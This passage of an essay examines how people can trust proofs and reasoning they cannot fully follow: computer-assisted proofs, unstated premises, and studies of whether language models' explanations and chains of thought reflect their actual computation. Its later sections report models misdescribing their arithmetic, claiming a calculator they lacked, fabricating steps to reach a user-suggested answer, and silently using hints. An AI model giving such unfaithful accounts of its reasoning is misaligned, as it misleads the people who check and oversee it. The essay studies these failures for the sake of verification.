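Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that this was nothing new, because calculation has always had an empirical side, whether a person or a machine does it. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper, for example, relies on having copied the digits correctly. If they are right, Tymoczko's argument makes much of older mathematics empirical too. Paul Teller objected that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. A student who cannot follow a good mathematician's long proof should not conclude that it is a proof only in some new sense. That may be true,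 but the student still needs some reason to think the proof is correct.

Part of the dispute comes from the word "survey". Secco and Pereira point out that Tymoczko sometimes uses it to mean taking in a whole proof at a glance and sometimes to mean checking it step by step. They borrow Bassler's 2006 distinction between local surveyability, the ability to verify each step, and global surveyability, the ability to see why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Mathematicians could see why checking every case on Appel and Haken's list would prove the theorem, even though they could not check every case themselves.

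The editors of the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, use "surveyable" in yet another sense. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), they consider computer-assisted proofs of exceptionally important theorems if referees can check the human part in the usual way and the computer part is surveyable, meaning that an interested person can readily check that the code does essentially what its authors claim. A mathematician can meet this requirement by understanding the program, without following everything it does.

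### Burge's argument from memory

In 1998 Tyler Burge gave a reason why understanding the program might be enough. His argument, as Duede and Davey explain it, begins with memory. Partway through a long proof, a mathematician may wonder whether they have already proved a lemma, a smaller result that the proof needs. They remember proving it that morning and carry on. If they first needed evidence that their memory was reliable, mathematical papers would have to include claims about their authors' memories, and all long proofs would be empirical.

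Burge holds instead that people may rely on memory without testing it first, as long as they have no reason to doubt it. The mathematician infers the theorem from the reasoning they remember, and the fact that they remember it is not a premise. Burge calls memory used this way a "rational resource". A thermometer is not one, because trusting it involves more than reasoning.

Burge then argues that a computer can be a rational resource too. Appel and Haken's program went through the cases as they would have, only faster, and they understood exactly how it worked. Duede and Davey call such a process *mathematically transparent*. Because the computer carried out Appel and Haken's own reasoning, they could accept its output as they would accept a memory. If they had learned that the machine had malfunctioned, they would have had to give up the theorem, but they did not have to rule out a malfunction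 beforehand. They did test the program. On this view, the tests helped to show that it was carrying out their reasoning, but their ground for believing the theorem was the reasoning itself.

The other mathematicians in Burge's example cannot treat the obscure genius's reasoning as an extension of their own, because they do not know what that reasoning is. They can only generalise from the genius's track record, which gives them inductive grounds. On this account, Appel and Haken's computer was not like Simon, because they understood what it was doing.

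Critics at the time were less convinced. Celebratio Mathematica mentions the objection that the proof amounted to "the computer says", and that this was no better than believing something because the mathematician John von Neumann said it. Unlike von Neumann's reasoning, though, the computer's check could be rerun. Appel, quoted by Secco and Pereira, called the result "an easily replicable proof" because a worried reader could write their own program, type in the data and run the check again.

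### How far is a computer like a memory?

The comparison with memory has a weak point, because Appel and Haken's computer did more than preserve earlier results. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, quotes Burge's definition of a "purely preservative" process as one that "introduces no subject matter" and adds nothing to the justification. Memory fits this definition when it keeps the earlier steps of a long proof available. Nobody had checked all the cases before the computer did, so its output was more like a colleague's report of a newly proved lemma than a memory of one.

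In the 1990s Burge argued that people can sometimes know something *a priori* because another person told them. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that by 2011 Burge had given this up and held that such knowledge is always empirical, though sometimes "barely". A listener has to perceive the speaker's words correctly, so the reliability of their senses is part of what justifies the belief. By contrast, once someone reading a diagram in a proof understands why a mathematical step holds, it does not matter whether they saw the diagram accurately.

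This later view also seems to apply to printouts. Appel and Haken had to read the computer's result and could not confirm it by thinking through the cases themselves. If the view does apply, Tymoczko may have been right to call their knowledge empirical. His comparison with Simon would still be misleading, because Appel and Haken understood the computer's method, while the Martians did not understand Simon's.

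Calling a result "empirical" also does not imply that it is less certain. According to Secco and Pereira, Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know the four colour theorem only through experience, but added that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's.

### An opaque prover and a transparent checker

Duede and Davey apply Burge's argument to AI. Their neural network had a perfect record and classed all 1,834 graphs as colourable. They conclude that it would give mathematicians strong inductive grounds for the four colour theorem but not mathematical knowledge, because nobody knows what algorithm it used.

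The situation changes if the network gives people something to check. Suppose it classed one of the graphs as impossible to colour, and mathematicians confirmed this by hand. They would then know the theorem was false, regardless of how the network had found the graph. It would also help if the network printed a colouring for every graph, since a simple program could confirm that no line joined two dots of the same colour.

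Duede and Davey also consider a language model that produces a proof too long for anyone to read. If the model writes the proof as a sequence of strictly logical steps, people can write a program to check that it starts from axioms and that each step follows by an accepted rule. At any moment, its programmers could in principle say what the program was doing, for example checking whether inference 15,435 correctly applied modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q".

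Duede and Davey argue that if this program finds no errors, people know that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true, even though nobody has read the proof or understands how the model found it. On this account, a person need not be able to repeat the inference but must understand how the program checks it. If the model claims to have a proof but cannot produce it, the program has nothing to check, and people can judge the claim only by the model's track record.

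### Transparency or reliability?

One might object that reliability is what matters. Suppose a network has sorted a billion graphs without a mistake, while a readable program has a bug that makes it wrong on one graph in a thousand. Anyone betting on the next graph of the same kind should follow the network. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge also holds that people are entitled only to beliefs that come from a reliable competence, though he thinks reliability alone is never enough.

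But a track record is a poor way to establish the reliability that a theorem needs. Even if the 1,834 graphs were similar to the test graphs, a single mistake could ruin the proof. If a network were right about 99.9% of such graphs and its errors were independent, it would have only about a 16% chance of getting all 1,834 right. To have a 99% chance, it would have to be wrong no more than about once in 180,000 graphs. To be 95% confident that it was that reliable, testers would need to see it make no errors on roughly 550,000 similar graphs.

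Someone who understands a program can instead argue that its method gives the right answer for every graph, including graphs unlike any it has been run on. Transparency therefore gives people a reason to expect reliability where they have no track record. It also helps them work out what an error affects. Appel and Haken could trace the error that Schmidt found and show that it did not affect the theorem. If the network made an error, its users would find it much harder to tell which other answers to doubt.

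Transparency and reliability are still different properties. A transparent method can run on a faulty machine, and then its output is unreliable however well people understand the code. Rerunning the code on other machines helps with this problem. An opaque system can be reliable enough for someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is probably true, but not for mathematicians who want to build on the theorem for decades, because every result that depends on it would also be in doubt.

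A proof can be transparent to one person and opaque to another, so a mathematician who has never read Appel and Haken's program must take their word that it works as they describe. Most people who believe the four colour theorem, or any other difficult theorem, likewise take someone else's word for the proof.

### When AI writes the checker

Duede and Davey imagine people writing the proof checker, but their argument requires that people understand how the program checks a proof, not that they wrote it. If a language model wrote a checker of a few hundred lines, and people read it and understood why it would accept only valid proofs, they would be no worse off than if a colleague had written it. Similarly, proof assistants are easier to trust because only a small part of the program, the kernel, makes the final check of each step.

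If the AI-written checker is too long or too strange for anyone to understand, people can trust its approval only as far as its track record justifies. A second program could check the first, but the same problem arises if nobody can understand that one either, so at some point people need a program they can follow. For example, an AI system might write a fast but unreadable checker together with a formal proof that it accepts only valid proofs. People could verify that formal proof once with a small, readable checker and then use the fast one.

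Using the same model to write both the proof and the checker adds a further risk. If the model has learned to treat an invalid rule as valid, it could use the rule in the proof and build it into the checker, which would then approve the proof every time. Testers could give the checker proofs they know to be faulty, but they might not think to include one that uses the invalid rule. A better precaution is to run the proof through a second checker that different people wrote independently. Reading the code also helps, but readers can miss mistakes, as they did for more than a decade with Kempe's proof.

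## What happens to premises that a different mind leaves unstated?

People rarely state everything their arguments depend on. Someone who says "the forecast is for rain, so you should take an umbrella" does not add that people should take umbrellas when rain is likely, because the listener already knows it. Logicians call an argument with at least one unstated premise an enthymeme. Feng and Hunter (2026) use this example in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* to show what is missing. If r stands for "the weather report predicts rain" and u for "you should take an umbrella", u does not follow from r alone, but it does follow from r and "if r then u" together.

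The listener could have filled the gap with "You should take an umbrella whenever I mention the weather." That premise would make the argument just as valid, but it would not occur to anyone. Listeners usually supply the right premise without noticing they have done so. A checker who follows an argument step by step relies on the same ability wherever the reasoner has left out a step.

### Three kinds of gap in a proof

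Mathematicians leave steps out too. In 2003 the philosopher Don Fallis distinguished three kinds of gap in proofs. His distinction relies on the idea of a basic mathematical inference, a step that mathematicians accept in a proof without further argument, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*.

An *inferential gap* is a mistake in which the series of statements the mathematician has in mind is not a proof. The flawed version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime has this kind of gap because it wrongly infers that a certain number is prime. That theorem is still true, but in other cases the theorem may be false. According to *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022), Peter Scholze found an inferential gap in Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Mochizuki rejects the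 criticism. A journal published the proof in 2021, but *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) notes that the mathematical community has not accepted it.

A proof has an *enthymematic gap* when the mathematician has a complete series of statements in mind but does not write them all down. Kurt Gödel published only a sketch of the proof of his second incompleteness theorem (roughly, that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency). Seoane (2025), in *Lagunas expresivas en la demostración euclidiana*, reports Fallis's view that the sketch had a large enthymematic gap but not an inferential one, because many mathematicians have since verified the full argument.

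An *untraversed gap* is a part of a proof that the mathematician has not checked directly. Suppose a proof has to cover two cases, x > y and y > x. The mathematician works through the first, sees that the second should go the same way with the letters swapped, and never writes it out, even in private. If nobody else has worked it out either, Fallis calls the gap universally untraversed.

Readers often cannot tell these gaps apart. The phrase "it is easy to see that" looks the same whether the author worked through the missing steps, felt sure they would work, or was wrong about them.

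### Why referees let most gaps pass

Fallis argued that proofs commonly contain "universally untraversed gaps", steps that no mathematician has checked in detail, and that mathematicians sometimes accept these proofs. Andersen interviewed mathematicians about refereeing for journals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the results to support Fallis. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* quotes Andersen's conclusion that such gaps in published proofs may not be few but are "quite innocent". The interviews suggest that referees accept a gap if an expert can see it and still be convinced by the proof. Referees may even ask an author to leave out more of the straightforward parts.

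*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) gives similar rules for grading proofs. Graders should ignore missing algebra that a competent reader could fill in mechanically. They should flag a gap if the rest of the proof depends on the missing step and a competent reader could not supply it by standard methods. One example is a claim that a case follows "by symmetry" when the two cases are not symmetric.

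Both standards depend on who is reading. In Seoane's example, Euclid proves that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal too. Euclid supposes that one side is longer and derives a contradiction, but never considers the case where the other is longer. Any trained reader can repeat the argument with the sides swapped. Seoane criticises Fallis for comparing the written proof only with what the author had in mind and ignoring the reader, whose abilities make this omission acceptable.

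Writers have to learn what their readers can fill in for themselves. *Mathematicians writing for mathematicians* (2019) describes how a doctoral student, Adam, and his supervisor, Thomas, spent two years revising Adam's very detailed first draft of a paper. Adam knew the subject well but had not yet written for research mathematicians, and one main purpose of the revisions was to make the paper suit those readers.

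Shared training does not always make gaps safe. Greiffenhagen, who interviewed 95 editors of mathematics journals, points out that checking whether an argument is a proof is surprisingly difficult. Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong years after he published it. According to Fukui, such errors survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Still, Voevodsky's readers knew what kind of argument he was making and could have checked it.

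### Why logic does not identify the missing premise

We cannot recover an unstated premise just by working out what would make the argument valid, because any argument becomes valid if we add "if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true". For example, "my neighbour has a red car, so it will snow on Friday" becomes valid, though no more convincing, if we add "if my neighbour has a red car, it will snow on Friday". In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier calls the added statement the associated conditional and objects that it is useless for criticism, because judging it is exactly as hard as judging the original argument.

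Adding any other statement that implies the associated conditional, including the conclusion itself, would also make the argument valid. There are indefinitely many such statements, so showing that one is false does not refute the argument, because the reasoner may have relied on another.

Banning trivial additions still leaves more than one way to fill in an argument's missing premises. Govier discusses a passage in which the historians Stephen Toulmin and June Goodfield argue that Voltaire's common sense about matter differed from ours, because the chemist Lavoisier helped to create ours. They conclude that we should be suspicious when it seems obvious that fire is not a substance. To make the argument valid, Govier adds that Lavoisier had not yet done his work in Voltaire's time, that what seems obvious depends on common sense, and that common sense that changes over time deserves suspicion.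 Even after two more additions, the argument may still not be valid, and Toulmin and Goodfield probably did not have all these premises in mind.

Some of what a reasoner relies on cannot be a premise. Lewis Carroll showed this in 1895 with a story in which Achilles tries to persuade a Tortoise who accepts "A" and "if A then Z" but refuses to conclude Z. The Tortoise asks for a further premise, "if A is true, and if A then Z, then Z is true". Once Achilles adds it, the Tortoise asks for another that connects all three premises to Z, and so on forever. At some point a reasoner has to move from premises to a conclusion by following a rule instead of stating it. If an unfamiliar mind follows different rules from ours, a complete list of its premises would not show us the difference.

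Readers therefore need more than logic to choose among the possible premises. Govier says they also use charity, which favours premises that are true or at least plausible, and evidence of what the arguer believes. These can conflict. Govier warns that readers who are too charitable ignore the possibility that other people think in ways we find odd or simply wrong.

Both guides become unreliable when the reasoner's mind is very different. Charity leads the checker to the premise that a sensible person would have used. The checker also has little evidence about the reasoner's other beliefs, and the reasoner's training may have given it habits that no person has. The checker may notice a gap where the reasoner would see none, but then the checker at least knows to ask about it. The greater danger is that the checker fills a gap with a familiar premise and never realises that the reasoner used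 a different one.

### Gaps between one practice and another

Something similar has happened between mathematicians of different periods. In his first proposition, Euclid constructs a triangle with three equal sides on a given line. He draws two circles, each centred on one end of the line and passing through the other, and uses a point where they cross as the third corner. The mathematician Thomas Hales, quoted in *Accepted proofs* (2023), points out that Euclid's axioms do not guarantee that the circles cross, although anyone who looks at the diagram can see that they do.

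Hamami argues in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* that steps like this do not fit any of Fallis's three kinds. In Euclid's time, reading a fact off a diagram was a legitimate way to justify it, so Euclid had not made a mistake, left out something he had in mind, or failed to check a step. The gap appears only under modern standards, which no longer accept a diagram as a justification. Hamami calls this a rigorization gap, and calls any gap between two mathematical practices an inter-praxis gap.

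This also makes it harder to count gaps. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a project to write Euclid's proofs in a formal language. The project marked 17 gaps in Book III. One is in Euclid's proof that when two chords of a circle cross, multiplying the lengths of the two pieces of each chord gives the same result. He covers the cases where both chords pass through the centre and where neither does, but not the case where only one does. The researchers supplied the missing case and acknowledge that what counts as a gap is partly a matter of judgement.

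Modern mathematicians could repair Euclid's proofs because they had his text and diagrams and had inherited much of his way of doing geometry. People checking an AI system may have less information. The system may have learned from examples alone, and perhaps nobody knows which facts about those examples it bases its conclusions on.

### An X-ray classifier

In 2018 Zech and colleagues reported that a neural network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had relied partly on which hospital took the picture. X-rays from different hospitals can differ in ways unrelated to the lungs, such as the machine's settings or a label near the edge. If one hospital has many more pneumonia patients than another, these details help predict the diagnosis.

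We can write the network's inference as an argument. Let F stand for whatever in the picture raises the network's score for pneumonia:

- **Premise:** This X-ray has F.
- **Conclusion:** This patient probably has pneumonia.

A doctor who saw only the picture and the score would naturally add a premise such as "F is a cloudy patch in the lung, and cloudy patches are often a sign of pneumonia". To the extent that the network relied on the hospital, its premise was closer to "F shows that the picture came from a hospital where many patients have pneumonia". The network need not have represented either sentence. Saying that it used the second premise means that its scores depended on the hospital, so they could mislead where the hospital and the disease were not linked in the same way.

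A made-up example shows how well such a premise can work. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients at hospital A have pneumonia, but only 10 of 1,000 at hospital B. A program ignores the lungs and gives every picture from A the same high score and every picture from B the same low one. If we pick one patient with pneumonia and one without at random from all 2,000, the patient with pneumonia has the higher score about 57% of the time and the lower score about 1% of the time, and the rest are ties. If we settle ties by tossing a coin, the program picks out the right patient about 78% of the time.

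On patients from hospital A alone, the same program would be right only 50% of the time, because it gives them all the same score. A doctor there already knows which hospital the patient is in and needs to know about the patient's lungs.

The premise about the hospital is true and supports the conclusion, since in the example a patient at A is 30 times as likely to have pneumonia as a patient at B. But the doctor's premise and the network's imply the same associated conditional, "if this X-ray has F, the patient probably has pneumonia". More test pictures from the same two hospitals would only confirm that conditional, so even a very large test could not show which premise the network used.

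### Is the unstated premise part of the argument?

Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, would object to calling either of these a missing premise. On Grennan's view, the argument "the stone was an emerald, so the stone was green" is complete as it stands, although textbooks usually say it leaves out the premise "all emeralds are green". Grennan argues that this generalisation gives no evidence about the stone's colour by itself, since it does not mention the stone. It supports the step from "emerald" to "green", which Grennan calls the inference claim. Anyone who gives the argument is already committed to that step, and can offer the generalisation as backing if someone challenges it.

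Grennan does think some arguments have missing premises. "All emeralds are green, so the stone was green" leaves out the evidence about the stone, which is that it was an emerald.

The difference matters when a generalisation has exceptions. Suppose 1% of emeralds are blue and the arguer knows it. The arguer would deny assuming that all emeralds are green, but could still think that a stone's being an emerald is a very good reason to expect it to be green. Grennan would ask the critic to estimate the probability that a stone is green given that it is an emerald, which is 0.99, and multiply it by the probability that the stone is an emerald. If the stone is certainly an emerald, the argument supports its conclusion to degree 0.99.

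Grennan's approach suits neural networks better than Fallis's definitions do. Fallis compares a written proof with the series of statements its author has in mind, and an image classifier may have no such series. With Grennan's approach, the checker can instead ask how reliable the step is and what makes it reliable.

A checker has to find the backing for a step, even if it is not strictly a premise, because the backing determines where the step holds. The figure of 0.99 holds for the emeralds now in circulation, so a jeweller whose supplier sells mostly blue ones should not use it. In the same way, the chance of pneumonia given F may be very different at a new hospital, depending on whether the step relies on a fact about lungs or about hospitals.

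### Can a machine supply the missing premise?

Feng and Hunter built a system to fill gaps in everyday arguments. It works in four stages:

1. A language model receives a premise and a claim and writes one, two or three short statements to link them.
2. Other programs translate all the sentences into logical formulas.
3. The system treats parts of the formulas as the same if they are similar enough in meaning. For example, "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" have a similarity of 0.85, which is above a threshold of 0.6.
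4. A logic program checks whether the premises contradict the denial of the claim. If they do, the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tested the system on two collections of examples. In one, called ANLI, each example gives the beginning and end of a short story: Jane was a professor teaching piano, and Jane spent the morning drinking coffee and reading. The collection supplies the link that none of Jane's students had a lesson that day. The other, ARCT, contains arguments about public questions, such as whether comment sections on websites have failed. The table gives the share of examples in which the system correctly found that the claim followed:

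| Linking premise | ANLI (stories) | ARCT (arguments) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The collection's own | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated step | 0.624 | 0.480 |
| Two generated steps | 0.660 | 0.496 |
| Three generated steps | 0.716 | 0.560 |

The collections' own premises barely helped, although a person can easily see how they connect the stated premise to the claim. The generated steps helped much more, probably because the language model wrote them to lead to the claim. The scores therefore measure how easily the system could get from the premise to the claim, not whether it had found what the arguer meant. They also cover only examples in which the claim should follow, so a system that always answered "it follows" would score 1. In separate tests that also included misleading links, longer chains still generally improved the results.

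In a follow-up reported in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) told the language model in advance whether the premise supported or contradicted the claim and had it write steps to fit. The system then sorted pairs of statements into support, contradiction or neither, a task where guessing would get about a third right. Its accuracy rose from 0.426 without added steps to 0.555 with four.

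One of their examples shows that the same gap can be filled in very different ways. The premise is that landfills produce a lot of odour, and the claim is that they are a bad way to handle rubbish. When the researchers asked for a single step, the model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact. When they asked for six, it wrote a chain from poor decomposition to harmful gases, air pollution and damage to human health. A person making the original argument might have meant only that the smell bothers the neighbours.

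A tool like this can show a checker one way to get from a premise to a conclusion. Language models learn from what people write, so they will probably tend to suggest premises that people would use. Given an X-ray and a diagnosis of pneumonia, a model would be more likely to mention cloudy lungs than the hospital's label, and would then repeat the doctor's mistake.

### Bringing unstated premises into the open

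A checker can ask the reasoner for more steps. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, Nick Katz's questions during refereeing exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. The extra steps are useful even if the checker does not fully trust the reasoner, because each one is another statement to test. For example, if the X-ray program marks a cloudy patch in the left lung, a doctor can look for it. But the patch may be real and still have had little effect on the program's score. A language model's written reasoning can likewise leave out things that influenced its answer.

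A checker can test what an answer depends on by varying the inputs. This requires cases in which the possible premises lead to different answers. For the X-ray program, these include patients with clear lungs at hospital A, patients with cloudy lungs at hospital B, and patients from a third hospital. The checker could also cover the labels at the edge of the picture and see whether the score changes. Varying the inputs can reveal a dependence that the reasoner could not report, but the checker has to think of the right change, because trying every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty details that can each be present or absent give more than a million combinations.

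In mathematics, a checker can ask for a proof in a form that doesn't let the author omit any steps. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a paper that claimed to settle a well-known problem by proving that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. A reviewer doubted the proof without looking for a particular error, and suggested writing it in Lean, a proof assistant. Fukui did this over several months, with AI agents doing most of the typing. For the last step, Fukui had to state a claim that the whole argument depended on but the manuscript had passed over. Stating it made clear that the manuscript had not proved it.

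Mathematicians also found and filled a number of gaps when they wrote out proofs of the four colour theorem and other major results for a computer to check, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A proof assistant also limits the problem that Carroll's Tortoise raised, because its rules of inference are fixed in advance and anyone can read them. The definitions and axioms can still contain hidden assumptions. The method also requires the conclusion to follow strictly from stated premises, whereas an X-ray only makes pneumonia more or less likely.

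## Does a system's explanation match the reasoning it used?

When a checker asks an AI system for the steps it left out, the system can nearly always write some, but even good steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. Researchers can sometimes look inside a model and compare the steps it wrote with the reasoning it used, and they have done so for a very simple sum.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

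In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. They found that it adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. It adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a total near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. The model has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

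The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. Many people also know by heart that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but at school they learn to carry the 1 into the tens column. The model doesn't carry the 1, because it gets the tens digit from the estimate.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in school. The researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same two paths as before.

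Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe carrying. Its method of adding developed as training adjusted its weights, like that of the small network that added by rotating around a circle. Neither process gave the model a description of its own method.

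### How the researchers traced the paths

A single unit in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers learn little by watching it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a stand-in for part of the model that replaces the units with up to 30 million "features", only a few hundred of which are active at any one token. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. For a given question, they calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then remove the weak connections to produce a diagram of the steps the model may have taken.

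The stand-in could work differently from the model, so the researchers tested the diagram by changing features in the model itself. When they suppressed the feature for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. The pattern is not exact, because suppressing the feature for the final 9 gave 91 instead of 92.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" also appeared in text that contains no sum. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1995 (1959 + 36), which the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998.

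The method takes as given which earlier words the model uses at each step and does not explain why it uses them. It also puts whatever the stand-in fails to reproduce into error terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they published examples from among those. The sum therefore shows that a model can be wrong when it explains its own reasoning, but not how often this happens.

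### Three written calculations

The model explained its sum after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model may use it to reach that answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a chain of thought faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer. A faithful chain of thought doesn't have to report every multiplication inside the network.

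Lindsey and colleagues found one chain of thought that seems to meet this standard and two that do not. To find the square root of 0.64, the model worked from the square root of 64, and the traced features matched this working. The model cannot calculate the cosine of 23,423 directly, but in one run it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The researchers found no trace of a calculation, though their method could have missed one.

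In another run, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the prompt mentioned that a person had worked out the result by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and writing that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other results, the model changed its written steps to reach them. In the square root problem, the model kept to the correct root whatever the prompt suggested.

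### Hints that models use but do not mention

Tracing takes too much work to cover thousands of answers, so most researchers run a simpler experiment. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check the chain of thought for any mention of the hint.

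Turpin and colleagues ran an early test in 2023, which Barez and colleagues summarise. They reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' written reasoning never mentioned the position and defended whichever answer they gave. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that the question therefore can't affect the answer only through the written steps.

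In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young then tested 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and similar hints. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, leaving out one kind of hint that only changed the order of the options. Another language model judged that the chain of thought had acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The figure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. It also depended on the hint:

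| What the hint told the model | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| An expert professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. When Young sorted the same 10,276 texts using keywords and a panel of three other models, the overall figure rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. In a companion paper, Young (2026) argues that faithfulness measured this way is not an objective property of a model. In each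 experiment, though, models often left out a hint that had changed their answer.

The result also depends on which text the checker reads. Reasoning models write a long working text and then a short answer for the user. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4% of cases only the working text acknowledged the hint, so someone who read just the answer would have missed it.

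### When the written steps do real work

When a chain of thought leaves out a hint, the rest of it may still be true. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these experiments confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short text must omit most of what happens in a network. When they allowed models to write more, the share that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90%. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that models write steps because the steps help them reach an answer, and mentioning a hint may not help. On this view, the hint often nudges real reasoning in one direction, so the text is not purely a justification made up afterwards.

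A model can also use a simple hint without writing out any reasoning. If it reads "the answer is C", it can write "C" straight away. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, used harder clues. The researchers chose mathematics problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten and added a clue to each, such as a note giving the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. If the model then got the problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

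METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complex for the model to use without writing anything down. Only three were plausible cases of the model neither showing its main steps nor mentioning the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint experiments, because a model could meet it by writing out the calculation without mentioning the clue it came from. Models often failed the stricter standard even when the clues were complex. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

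Researchers can also test whether a model uses its written steps by changing one. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model needs the step, the error should carry through to the answer. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the error carried through in 3.9% of cases on school word problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Because Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the word problems and claims in the others, they also compared tasks with the same kind of change. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of cases on difficult multi-step arithmetic.

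On easy problems, then, the model's answers mostly didn't depend on the text it wrote. Barez and colleagues give an example where a reader could notice this. A model writes that the longest side of a right-angled triangle is 16, but then uses the correct length, 13, to calculate the perimeter. The 13 must have come from somewhere other than that written step.

A checker therefore has more reason to trust a chain of thought when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without one. Even then, the text may be incomplete. Jia and Mu's test can show that the answer depends on a written step, but it cannot rule out that the answer also depends on something else.

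### Reasoning that leaves no text

Ordinary language models do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before it wrote "Austin", features for Texas became active inside the network, although the question never mentioned Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model had used the state as an intermediate step that did not appear in its text.

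Some researchers are building models that do much more of their reasoning in this way. An ordinary model calculates a long list of numbers, called a vector, uses it to choose the next token, and reads that token back in. A latent reasoning model skips the token and feeds the vector back in. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes two such methods. COCONUT trains a model by gradually replacing its written steps with vectors, while CODI trains it to compress written reasoning into vectors. With either method, the model does a set number of rounds of this and then writes its answer in text.

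Reasoning in vectors instead of text saves computation. It may also let a model keep several possibilities open, since *The Latent Space* (2026) says one vector can combine several lines of reasoning. But *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) points out that there is no human-readable version to compare the vectors with. Researchers can look for the words closest to a vector, or change the vectors and see whether the answer changes as expected, as *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) does. A checker would need such tools just to begin, whereas anyone can at least read a chain of thought.

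These were still mainly research methods in 2026. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that latent reasoning models typically use only about ten vectors per problem, while the models in Young's experiments typically wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens. It is unclear whether any widely used commercial model reasons in vectors. Models could also replace readable words with special tokens that are not words, rather than with vectors, as *Thinking Without Words* (2026) proposes.

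### People misreport their reasons too

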